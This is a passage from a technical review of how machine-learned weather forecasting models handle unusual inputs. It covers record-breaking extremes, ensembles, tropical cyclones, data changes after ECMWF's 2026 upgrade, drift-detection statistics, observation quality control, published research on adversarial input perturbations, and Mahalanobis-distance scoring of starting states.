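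The Dubai case also shows that an OOD score depends heavily on what is being compared. The low-level wind and the humidity were each high for Dubai but not unprecedented. Only their combination, the amount of moisture moving north, was outside the local record. A score computed for one variable at a time would not have detected this, and a score for the combination at Dubai would have raised an alarm about a good forecast. The event was not unusual among storms across the whole hemisphere, and in this case that comparison was a better indicator of forecast quality.

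### Starting from another climate

A warmer climate can also produce weather outside the training data. In *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026) ran four models for ten days from the weather of 1955, of 2023, and of 2049 as simulated by a climate model.

Started from the 2049 states, GraphCast drifted towards colder weather like that in its training data, mostly over northern land in summer. GenCast became too warm over the southern oceans and had lost nearly all its skill by day ten, with the worst losses near the poles. AIFS and the hybrid NeuralGCM were more stable. All four models stayed skilful in the middle of the troposphere under present-day conditions, but they lost skill near the ground and in the stratosphere in the altered climates.

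GraphCast's drift would be hard to see on a chart because it makes a future heatwave look more like a present-day one. But the 2049 states come from both a warmer climate and a different model than the training data, and the test can't fully separate the two effects. The failure also isn't universal. Rackow and colleagues, cited in Sun and colleagues' hurricane paper, found that short-range forecasts held up relatively well under climate change.

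### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Single storms and simulated climates are weak evidence of how often real forecasts fail. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, assembled a much larger sample. They counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid cell and calendar month. Over land, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can produce thousands of heat records, so the records are far from independent.

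The researchers compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run of the IFS, in 2020, and repeated the test for 2018 with the forecasts available. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to operational analyses. The machine-learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all 2020 weather. For record-breaking events, HRES did better at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days.

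The machine-learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecast values at each place had a soft limit. HRES's error grew much less, and for cold records it hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

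*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 peer-reviewed papers, mostly supports this ranking. It found machine-learned models competitive on extremes like those in the training data, but physics-based models better on record-breaking events. However, few of the papers cover record-breaking events, and nearly all of those papers test deterministic models trained on squared error. The review also excludes preprints, so it omits the October 2026 replies to Zhang and colleagues.

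The review's case studies are more mixed than its overall conclusion. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the US High Plains and the temperature fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds at one point. Three to four days ahead, machine-learned models placed and timed the front better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the machine-learned models did not reproduce the extreme drop. During the record rain in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast placed the rain better than HRES but underestimated the amount.

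### Why a perfect forecast is too cold on record days

Deterministic models that minimize squared error are trained to predict the conditional mean. The October replies first note that even a perfect forecast of this mean looks too mild when checked only on days that turned out to be extreme.

Suppose that, given everything known when the forecast goes out, Thursday's temperature has a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The record is 40 °C. The perfect mean forecast is 38 °C, and over many such Thursdays its average error is zero. About 16% of them break the record. On those days, the average temperature is

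$$E[Y \mid Y>40] = 38 + 2\,\frac{\varphi(1)}{1-\Phi(1)} = 38 + 2\times\frac{0.242}{0.159} \approx 41.05,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The forecast is therefore about 3 °C too cold on record days, and nobody could have improved it in advance. Raising the bar makes it look worse:

| Days kept | Share of all days | Average temperature | Forecast too cold by |
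|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40 °C | 16% | 41.1 °C | 3.1 °C |
| Above 42 °C | 2.3% | 42.7 °C | 4.7 °C |
| Above 44 °C | 0.13% | 44.6 °C | 6.6 °C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly with the margin, much like the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, although this forecast has no cap and no trouble with extrapolation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) give the general proof in *Beyond the record*. They add that the theory doesn't predict the exact shape of real curves, because those curves mix many places and forecast situations.

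The selection effect explains the growing shortfall, but not why HRES did better. If HRES forecasts were random draws from the same distribution, they would still average 38 °C on the record days, so they would also be 3 °C too cold on average. Their RMSE on those days would be 3.8 °C, against 3.2 °C for the mean forecast, because random draws add scatter. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Its forecasts may have contained more information about those days, or the machine-learned models may have fallen short of the conditional mean. Two less interesting possibilities are that HRES predicts extremes too often, which this kind of test rewards, and that it was judged against a more favourable reference.

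### How the scoring decides the winner

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often HRES and the operational versions of three machine-learned models predicted records in 2022, at lead times of one to ten days. It uses ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth for all four. Zhang is also the first author of the disputed study. In the table below, the miss rate is the share of observed records that the model did not predict, and the false-alarm ratio is the share of predicted records that did not occur.

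| Model | Heat: miss rate | Heat: false-alarm ratio | Wind: miss rate | Wind: false-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES caught the most records, but it predicted heat records about 1.5 times as often as they happened. It generally did best on a score computed only on days with an observed record, which leaves out false alarms. The machine-learned models did clearly better at longer lead times on a score that includes false alarms. That score is also biased, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

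The researchers then recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way, which removes consistent over- or underprediction. The recalibrated forecasts were roughly equally informative about records, with Pangu-Weather's somewhat less so. A low forecast from GraphCast can therefore still be informative to someone who knows how much the model tends to underpredict. But the miss rates in the table are the relevant figures for a user who takes the map at face value.

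The choice of reference matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues followed a common practice and judged the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. They also compared the operational versions of these models with HRES on that analysis, and HRES still performed better. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and changed only the reference. For two-day forecasts of heat records, GraphCast's RMSE against ERA5 was 1.42 K and HRES's was 2.27 K. Against the operational analysis, on the same cases, GraphCast's was 1.40 K and HRES's was 0.87 K. Each model had the lower error on the data closest to its own. Only 2,548 of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 were also records in the operational analysis.

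On observed wind records, however, HRES had the smaller error whichever reference the researchers used. Some of its advantage against ERA5 may come from over-forecasting, since it predicted 4,438 wind records two days ahead and ERA5 has only 2,676. Over-forecasting cannot explain its advantage against the operational analysis, which has 5,096. For temperature, the claim that deterministic models cannot extrapolate therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference. Their weakness in extreme winds is better established, whatever its cause.

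### Ensembles on record days

An ensemble gives a probability of reaching 42 °C, which a single forecast of 38 °C does not, so evaluators can check that probability without comparing an average with a single run.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022 from the IFS ensemble and two machine-learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 (a Google DeepMind model trained on the CRPS) and WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast). They also included the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services issue.

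Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of the heat records exceeded every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. In London on 19 July 2022, the observed temperature exceeded every IFS member in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead. WeatherGen gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

Even a perfect ensemble misses some records in this sense. In the 38 °C example, 12% of the days above 40 °C would be hotter than all 50 members of an ensemble drawn from the true distribution. If the record were 42 °C, the share would be 60%. The percentages therefore depend on how surprising the records were, and 15% does not prove that an ensemble is faulty. But all the ensembles were tested on the same weather, so the weather alone does not explain the large gap between them.

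An ensemble that is too warm or too wide could also have a low miss rate. The corrected IFS ensemble had a miss rate of only 9 to 16%, but it predicted records too often. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected IFS ensemble's Brier score for records by 24%, WeatherGen by 21% and the corrected IFS by 14%. The two machine-learned ensembles also predicted about as many records as occurred, whereas 1.48 times as many records occurred as the uncorrected IFS ensemble predicted.

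These results use the operational analysis as the truth. Against ERA5, the advantage shrank, and in some comparisons the IFS ensemble did better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked 5,778 weather stations, where the machine-learned ensembles again did better, but by less. At the stations, 50 to 52% of records lay above every member of the machine-learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for the IFS ensemble. Part of the increase is probably because a grid cell averages over an area, while a thermometer measures at one point. The study covers one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since increased its ensemble's resolution.

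### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds when the weather exceeds the record by a wide margin. They measured the margin, or depth, in standard deviations of the monthly extreme from year to year. If the July record is 40 °C and the highest July temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a depth of 2 means 43 °C. They evaluated four machine-learned ensembles on weather from 2022, at lead times of two to ten days. The ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast. Their main score is a CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold. It penalises an ensemble for missing a record and for predicting one that doesn't occur.

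For heat, the machine-learned ensembles' advantage over the IFS ensemble grew with depth past the old record. Two days ahead, it was 18 to 34% at the old record and 55 to 62% at a depth of 2. For cold, the advantage mostly persisted. For wind, the small GenCast was worse than the IFS ensemble throughout. The other three were 16 to 19% better at the old record two days ahead, but at a depth of 2 ten days ahead, only ArchesWeatherGen was still better, and U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5% worse.

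The heat result is weaker than it looks, because only 28 cases in the year reached a depth of 2, counting each grid cell and time separately, and some of them belong to the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from days without a record. The IFS ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, so the other ensembles scored well by predicting it less often. On the few days when it did occur, three of the four did slightly worse than the IFS ensemble, and the fourth did about the same. For cold at the same depth and two days' lead, all four did better than the IFS ensemble on the days when it occurred.

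The two studies use different references, grids and thresholds, which may explain why the IFS ensemble predicts too few heat records in one and far too many in the other. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the IFS has a slightly different climate from ERA5, which defines their thresholds, and that part of the growing heat advantage may come from this mismatch.

Together, the two studies undermine the general claim that machine-learned models cannot forecast beyond local records, but they don't show that the models can extrapolate. A record in one place may be ordinary in another, as with the rain in Dubai, and neither study removed similar events from the training data. WeatherNext 2 was also trained on data up to 2021, so its training data included some extremes that the older models' data did not.

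### Tropical cyclones with ensembles

The machine-learned ensembles still produce storms that are too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For 2025, it compared FGN (the model behind WeatherNext 2) and the operational GenCast with the IFS ensemble.

FGN predicted storm position more accurately for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough detected tracks to compare. It also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. But both machine-learned ensembles underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within about 10% of the operational analysis. The stated probabilities were also not fully reliable, because the observed value too often fell in the wrong part of the ensemble.

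The training data is a likely source of the weak winds. ERA5 underestimates the winds of tropical cyclones, and the forecast storms resembled those in ERA5 even though both models had later training on operational analyses. Unlike the training data in the FourCastNet experiment, which had no strong storms, the data here includes strong storms with winds that are too low, so a model can forecast a storm too weakly even when it closely resembles storms in the training data.

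A storm's peak wind and lowest pressure were also nearly as strongly correlated in the forecasts as in the analysis, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for the analysis. A forecaster checking the storm for internal consistency would therefore have found little wrong.

### Which of these misses are silent

If a user of the earlier 38 °C forecast can tolerate an error of 3 °C and the temperature reaches 42 °C, the forecast has failed. The failure is silent if the user had only a deterministic forecast with no stated probability. If the same information had come as an ensemble, about 8 of 50 members would have been above 40 °C and one above 42 °C. The ensemble mean would have been just as wrong, but the user would have had a warning of a possible record, so the failure would not have been silent.

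Someone with a deterministic forecast can partly make up for the missing probability by using past errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C at that place, the user can calculate the same 16% chance of a record. This works as long as errors in unfamiliar weather are like those in the past, which was not true of FourCastNet when it was trained without strong storms. Its usual scores stayed good, but its forecasts of category 5 storms were very poor.

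An ensemble fails silently when the outcome lies well outside the range of its members. Between 39 and 45% of heat records were hotter than every IFS member. That share is an upper limit on the ensemble's silent failures for heat records, at least for users who read the whole ensemble. Some of those records will have exceeded the warmest member by only a few tenths of a degree, which most users can tolerate. Fewer heat records exceeded every member of the machine-learned ensembles, but the IFS ensemble is still the safer guide to the peak winds of tropical cyclones.

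Adding ensemble members or models helps only if they don't all fail in the same cases. Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tend to go wrong on the same records, perhaps because they learned from the same data. For Hurricane Lee, none of the 255 forecasts from five separately trained networks included a category 5 storm. All five networks had the same gap in their training data, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

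## Changes, faults and manipulation in the input data

Forecasts can also fail in ordinary weather when the input data have changed. A forecast centre may upgrade the system that produces its analyses, a satellite may stop transmitting, a program may write a field in the wrong units, or someone may tamper with the measurements. Some of these changes last for weeks, so a monitor can look for them across many days of input.

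### An upgrade that made some models worse

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS from Cycle 49r1 to Cycle 50r1. AIFS and many other machine-learned models start from IFS analyses, so their input changed on the same day. The main changes ECMWF lists include new ocean and sea-ice models and greater use of temperature measurements taken two metres above the ground.

*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) describes a test that ECMWF ran before the switch. ECMWF had two sets of analyses of the weather from 21 January to 20 March 2026, one from each cycle. It started five machine-learned models from both sets: Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet, GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS v1.1. It scored the upper-air forecasts against analyses from the same cycle as their starting state, and the surface forecasts against weather station observations.

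The IFS's own forecasts improved with the new cycle. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before, but GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS v1.1 got worse.

Part of the damage was regional. GraphCast's six-day temperature forecasts for the 850 hPa level, about 1.5 km up, became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and their errors there grew. The average bias over the whole northern hemisphere hardly changed. Such faults are easy to miss in an average. If 5% of the hemisphere becomes 1 K colder, the mean falls by only 0.05 K. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that the new treatment of sea ice could explain the cold bias, which would look like ordinary cold weather on a chart.

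The three models that got worse had all been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning narrows the gap between ERA5, which was made with a 2016 version of the IFS, and more recent analyses, but it also adapts the network to the peculiarities of the analyses used.

This can make forecasts worse. Suppose the old analyses are 1 K too warm over sea ice, and a fine-tuned network learns to treat air reported at −10 °C as if it were at −11 °C. If the new cycle corrects the fault and gives −11 °C for the same air, the network treats it as if it were at −12 °C, and its forecast becomes too cold.

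The five models also differ in design and training, so the experiment doesn't prove that fine-tuning was the cause. A cleaner test would compare the same model with and without fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model that loses some accuracy may still be better than one that was never fine-tuned, so the result isn't a reason for centres to avoid fine-tuning.

All five models received the same new analyses. A drift test on those analyses would have given the same result for Pangu-Weather as for GraphCast, although only GraphCast got worse. An alarm about changed input is therefore a reason to check the forecasts, but it can't show which model has a problem.

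### Retraining for the new analyses

ECMWF had five months of prototype data from Cycle 50r1 to adapt AIFS. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using the data. The first added a final round of training on the prototype data alone, but the network either overfitted to those few months or failed to pick up the new behaviour, depending on how fast it learned. The second mixed the prototype data with the older operational analyses. This worked better, and ECMWF used it for AIFS v2, which went live on the same day as the IFS upgrade.

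When both versions started from the new analyses, v2 did better than v1.1, but it had not fully adapted to the new cycle. In the Arctic, its errors in two-metre temperature were up to 30% larger than those of v1.1 under the old cycle, with each version judged against its own cycle's analysis. Chantry and colleagues attribute this to the new cycle's more realistic snow on sea ice, which changes temperatures near the surface. Errors also grew in the tropics, where the ocean coupling had changed. These increases were less evident against observations, so they may come partly from the change in the analysis used as the reference. Chantry and colleagues expect the next version to benefit from more new-cycle data that covers more of the year.

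ECMWF stopped running the four outside models when the new cycle began. The loss of accuracy prompted the decision, but the models were also ageing. Aurora and Pangu-Weather don't forecast precipitation, and the developers of GraphCast and FourCastNet had moved on to ensemble models. Anyone can still run the old models from ECMWF's open data, but those who run GraphCast now get the degraded forecasts, and nothing in the output indicates it.

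### Everyday faults

ECMWF announced the change of cycle months ahead and could test for it, but most faults come without notice. ECMWF's *How to monitor observations to ensure the best possible forecasts* reports more than 40 significant problems with observation data in 2022 and describes one that analysts found during their daily review of the forecasts.

When a satellite fails, data assimilation fills the gap, so the machine-learned model still receives a complete analysis. The analysis is less accurate where the satellite mattered most, but the loss can't be detected from its format.

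Other faults arise after assimilation, when software prepares the fields for the model. A simple range check can catch some of them. For example, weather data often describe the height of a pressure surface by its geopotential, which is the height multiplied by gravity, and confusing the two makes every value wrong by a factor of nearly ten. Other errors leave every value within the permitted range. In an archive of past forecasts from the Chinese weather service, a processing error had turned sea-ice cover into either 0 or 1, removing the fractions in between. ECMWF recorded the error when it replaced the data in 2016. A range check would miss the same error in a model's input.

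A field can be complete and correctly scaled but out of date, for instance if a program reads last week's sea-surface temperatures. The definition of a field may also change. The amount of water that a soil-moisture value represents depends on the land model that produced it, so the same value from two centres can describe soils of different wetness.

Faulty input sometimes produces a visibly wrong forecast. In December 2025, a user reported on ECMWF's forum, in *Difficulties running inference with AIFS v1.1*, that forecasts from two home-made input pipelines had drifted to a physically impossible atmosphere within three days. The fault can go unnoticed if the model instead pulls its input back towards normal weather, as Aurora did when researchers started it from a picture of a cat.

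*Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to the model's starting fields. The model mostly kept the large-scale pattern, and most variables eventually returned to realistic values, but surface pressure and relative humidity never fully recovered. The study concludes that the model may misstate the intensity and lifetime of extreme events when its input is imperfect. A forecast with a reasonable global pattern could therefore still have the wrong hurricane strength.

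### How assimilation screens observations

Weather centres began filtering out bad measurements long before machine learning. The central quantity is the departure of an observation from the short forecast that assimilation starts with,

$$d = y - H(x_b),$$

where $y$ is the observation, $x_b$ is the short forecast, and $H$ converts the forecast into what the instrument should have measured. For a thermometer, $H$ is little more than interpolation to the right place. For a satellite, it calculates the radiation that the forecast atmosphere would emit.

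ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes several stages of observation screening. Early stages reject observations from blocklisted sources and those that fail checks that use the short forecast. A later stage compares observations with one another, removing duplicates and thinning dense data. Assimilation can then give outliers less weight without discarding them.

A basic version of the departure check appears in JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters*, the software guide of the US Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation. It flags an observation if

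$$|y - (H(x_b) + b)| > t\,\sigma_o,$$

where $b$ is a correction for known bias, $\sigma_o$ is the expected observation error and $t$ is a chosen multiple. The software can then reject the observation or assume a larger error for it. JCSDA also offers a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior probability that the observation is grossly wrong and updates it using the departure.

Suppose a ship reports a pressure of 978 hPa where the short forecast has 985 hPa. With $\sigma_o = 1$ hPa and $t = 5$, the check flags the report. This protects the analysis if the ship's barometer is broken, but if a storm has deepened faster than forecast, the check may have removed the best evidence of it. A machine-learned model will then start from a storm that is too weak.

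A barometer that always reads 2 hPa too low would pass this check every time. Repeated use of its reports can pull the analysis towards the wrong value. The next short forecast starts from that analysis, so the departure may shrink while the error remains. Nearby stations limit this effect, but there are few over the oceans or near the poles.

Departure checks also can't test an observation that never arrived, so a centre has to count the incoming observations as well. The checks run before the gridded input is made, so they can't catch later errors in units, dates or definitions. The change to Cycle 50r1 would have passed any such check, because the observations were sound and the new analyses were, if anything, better.

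ECMWF's prototypes that forecast directly from observations have no assimilation step to reconcile conflicting measurements, so they need another way to catch bad ones. Schmidt, Akila and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and reproducibility for data-driven weather forecasting*, warn that a single faulty sensor may degrade a machine-learned forecast more than a physics-based one, whose built-in constraints partly limit the effect.

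### Tests for drift

Drift tests compare recent input with a reference period. Schmidt and colleagues recommend starting with simple statistics, such as the mean, the variance and the number of values within certain limits. Let $z_t$ be one number per day, such as the average temperature of a region in the analysis. Over the last $w$ days, its running mean and variance are

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} z_{t-k}, \qquad s_t^2 = \frac{1}{w-1}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1}(z_{t-k}-\bar z_t)^2.$$

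A change in the mean may indicate a new bias. A falling variance may mean the analysis has become smoother, for example because it uses fewer observations.

Two samples can have the same mean and variance but different shapes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution. If $F_1(x)$ is the share of reference values at or below $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the same share for recent values, the test uses the largest gap between the two,

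$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|.$$

The test then gives a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution.

With very large samples, this probability becomes unhelpful. For two sets of 100,000 independent values, a gap of just one percentage point gives a *p*-value of about 0.0001, even if the difference has no practical effect. Schmidt and colleagues therefore prefer a distance for large datasets, such as the Wasserstein distance. For a single variable, it is the area between the two curves,

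$$W = \int |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|\,dx.$$

If the samples are the same size, it can be computed by sorting both and averaging the differences between values of the same rank. The result is in the variable's units, so a user can judge whether a difference of 0.02 K or 2 K matters.

Control charts, which come from factory quality control, follow the data day by day. The simplest raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the reference mean $\mu$. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up smaller deviations. To detect a fall, it computes

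$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{\mu - z_t}{\sigma} - k\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the reference standard deviation, and raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Common choices are $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) compared three-sigma and CUSUM charts on medical images. Three-sigma charts worked well for detecting single unusual images, and CUSUM charts for small, lasting changes. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the method detected within two days that the share of wrong images had risen from 0–1% to 3–5%. Charts of simple image statistics, such as the mean and variance, could not reliably separate chest X-rays from other images, so the method needed features learned by a neural network.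 Weather maps change more from day to day and are strongly correlated in time, so the two-day figure doesn't apply to forecasting.

### A worked example

Suppose a region's average temperature, measured as the difference from normal for the date, has a long-term mean of 0 K and a standard deviation of 1 K. After an unannounced software change, the analysis is 1 K too cold there. These are the next ten days:

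| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from normal (K) | −0.6 | −1.7 | −0.3 | −2.1 | −1.2 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −2.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| CUSUM | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

No single day is more than 3 K below normal, so the three-sigma chart gives no alarm. The CUSUM passes 5 on day 8.

The other two tests use ten earlier days as the reference, with values of −1.6, −1.1, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6 K. After sorting, each recent value is exactly 1 K below its counterpart, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 K. The largest gap between the cumulative shares is 0.4. With so few values, a gap that large could easily occur by chance, and the *p*-value is about 0.31, far above the usual limit of 0.05. With the same gap between two samples of 40 days each, the *p*-value would be about 0.002,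 and the test would report a change.

### Why season and persistence cause false alarms

The last calculation assumes that the 40 days are independent. Weather persists, so a cold Tuesday usually follows a cold Monday, and 40 days contain much less than 40 days' worth of separate evidence. A common correction uses the correlation $r$ between one day and the next to estimate an effective sample size,

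$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 0.6$, the 40 days count as 10. The *p*-value goes back to about 0.31, and the apparent detection disappears.

Lanzante simulated daily data in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation* and found that the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave false positives at rates of roughly 30 to 50% when serial correlation was as high as it can be for daily temperature. Using the effective sample size largely prevented these false positives, but it overcorrected and missed some real differences, with an error rate of about 5 to 10%. Lanzante therefore provides adjusted significance levels from simulations that include the correlation.

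The CUSUM alarm on day 8 has the same weakness. With $r = 0.6$, the total over a long run of days varies about twice as much as it would if the days were independent. Natural cold spells will therefore push the chart over its limit much more often than its designer intended. A higher limit reduces these false alarms but takes longer to detect real changes.

The seasons cause a simpler problem, because a test on raw temperatures would raise an alarm every spring. If a region warms by 0.1 K a day, the averages of two successive 40-day periods differ by 4 K, four times the fault in the example. Subtracting the normal value for the date, or comparing with the same weeks in earlier years, removes most of this effect. Neither method removes the effect of an unusually mild winter, and a warming climate gradually makes the old normals too cold.

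For a planned upgrade, a centre can avoid both problems by running the old and new systems side by side, as ECMWF did with Cycle 50r1. Subtracting one analysis from the other for the same hour removes most of the variation due to weather and season, so a difference of 1 K can stand out within days. This comparison isn't possible for an unannounced fault, because there is no second analysis to subtract.

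More charts also produce more false alarms. Even with independent, normally distributed data, a three-sigma chart gives a false alarm on about 0.27% of days. A centre that watches 100 input fields this way should expect one about every four days, and more often if it also divides each field into regions. It needs those regions, however, because a global average can hide a regional change. Even the full distribution of a global field contains no information about location. If a program writes a temperature map with north and south exchanged, the mean, the variance and the results of both distribution tests do not change. Comparing the map with normal values at each place would expose the error at once, which is one reason to score each starting state as well as the stream.

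### Control charts in daily use at ECMWF

ECMWF has long applied this kind of chart to its observations. *Recent developments in the automatic checking of Earth system observations* (Dahoui, Bormann and colleagues) describes a system that tracks statistics for each instrument, such as the number of reports and the spread of their departures from the short forecast. The system uses two sets of limits, called "soft" and "hard". The soft limits detect sudden changes and are calculated from the past ten days, excluding the latest two. They adjust quickly, so a persistent fault soon counts as normal. The hard limits are meant to detect slow drift, and the system recalculates them every three months to allow for the season.

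An alarm may come from an error in the short forecast rather than a fault in the instrument, because the departure contains both. The system therefore checks where the departures grow. If a satellite's departures grow in every region, the data are probably bad. If they grow in only one or two neighbouring regions, the cause is more likely to be the model or the weather. In October 2018, for example, unusually low methane and a warm stratosphere over Antarctica set off an alarm for a satellite instrument.

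Dahoui's *Use of machine learning for the detection and classification of observation anomalies* describes a newer version that replaces the limits with neural networks. One network learns the normal behaviour of each data group from the past three months and another from the past twelve, with the seasonal cycle removed where necessary. A large difference between the expected and actual statistics triggers a warning, and a second algorithm estimates its severity and likely cause. When the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano erupted in January 2022, its shock wave disturbed the data from many satellites at once. The second algorithm correctly attributed the warnings to something other than faulty data, mainly because so many independent sources had changed together.

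Dahoui reports fewer false alarms than with the older system, but gives no rates. The older system was particularly weak at judging severity, and could rate a moderate change as severe if the statistic barely varied from day to day. In slides on the same work, Dahoui notes that outright false alarms were uncommon, but that many alarms required no action and experts needed time to separate data faults from model faults. The checks described in the article ran after assimilation, so a bad observation could already have affected the analysis by the time a warning appeared. ECMWF was planning to add checks before assimilation.

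These systems monitor the observations. A machine-learned model also needs checks on the finished analysis, exactly as it enters the network, because errors in units, dates and definitions appear there.

### Deliberately altered observations

Deliberately chosen input errors can damage a forecast more than most random faults. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) made small changes to GenCast's input that produced false forecasts of hurricane-force winds, extreme heat and torrential rain.

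The altered forecasts also hid real disasters. Cyclone Amphan of 2020 released its rain over the sea and weakened before reaching land, and Hurricane Katrina no longer struck New Orleans. Amphan's decline looked plausible at every step. The forecast without the European heatwave of 2006 was less convincing, because it showed only 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably have questioned in summer.

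The changes were smaller than the normal uncertainty of the analysis. Imgrund and colleagues equate them to altering less than 0.1% of the measurements. They tried to detect the changes with a statistical test for extra variance, assuming that the normal error was known exactly, which is not true at any real centre. The test detected about 3% of the altered inputs for wind and temperature, and 0.2% for rain. A monitor that measures only how much error the input contains is therefore a poor defence against such changes.

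*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in FourCastNet. Random noise hardly affected the average forecast, but deliberately chosen changes to the input altered it substantially. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be vulnerable to manipulation.

Both studies changed the gridded input directly rather than passing false measurements through a working assimilation system, where other observations and the short forecast could weaken their effect. Imgrund and colleagues consider their limits on the changes realistic, but acknowledge that an attacker would need access to the model and would have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced old ones. Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, report no such manipulation of an operational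 system and expect it would take considerable expertise and sustained effort.

Mahendran and colleagues still recommend monitoring, because it limits what an attacker can change without detection. They also recommend controlling access to the data and encrypting the processing of satellite data, neither of which requires telling a small deliberate error from a natural one. Dahoui also suggests training ECMWF's observation checker on simulated tampering, which would help mainly against the kinds of tampering simulated.

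## Scoring the starting state by distance and density

Drift tests need days or weeks of input, but a forecaster also wants to know whether the analysis that has just arrived is safe to use as a starting state. Distance and density methods give that state a single OOD score by comparing it with the training data. They don't use the forecast, so a centre can compute the score before the model runs. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that even modest departures from the training distribution can degrade a machine-learned forecast, which is a reason to try scoring the starting state. Its remedy is to adjust the starting state and leave the model unchanged.

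### Distance from the average state

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the training average, allowing for the way the variables normally vary together. Let the vector $x$ hold the values that describe a state, let $\mu$ be their average in the training data, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. The squared distance is

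$$d^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu).$$

A centre has to keep only $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the training data.

Take the wind at one place and the slope of the pressure surface that should go with it, each measured in standard deviations from normal. If their correlation is 0.9, the formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19}.$$

A day with a strong wind and a steep slope, (2, 2), has a squared distance of 4.2. A day with an equally strong wind but an unusually weak slope, (2, −2), has a squared distance of 80. If both variables are normally distributed, about 12% of days lie further out than the first day and practically none lie further out than the second. Checking one variable at a time would not distinguish the two days, because every value is two standard deviations from normal.

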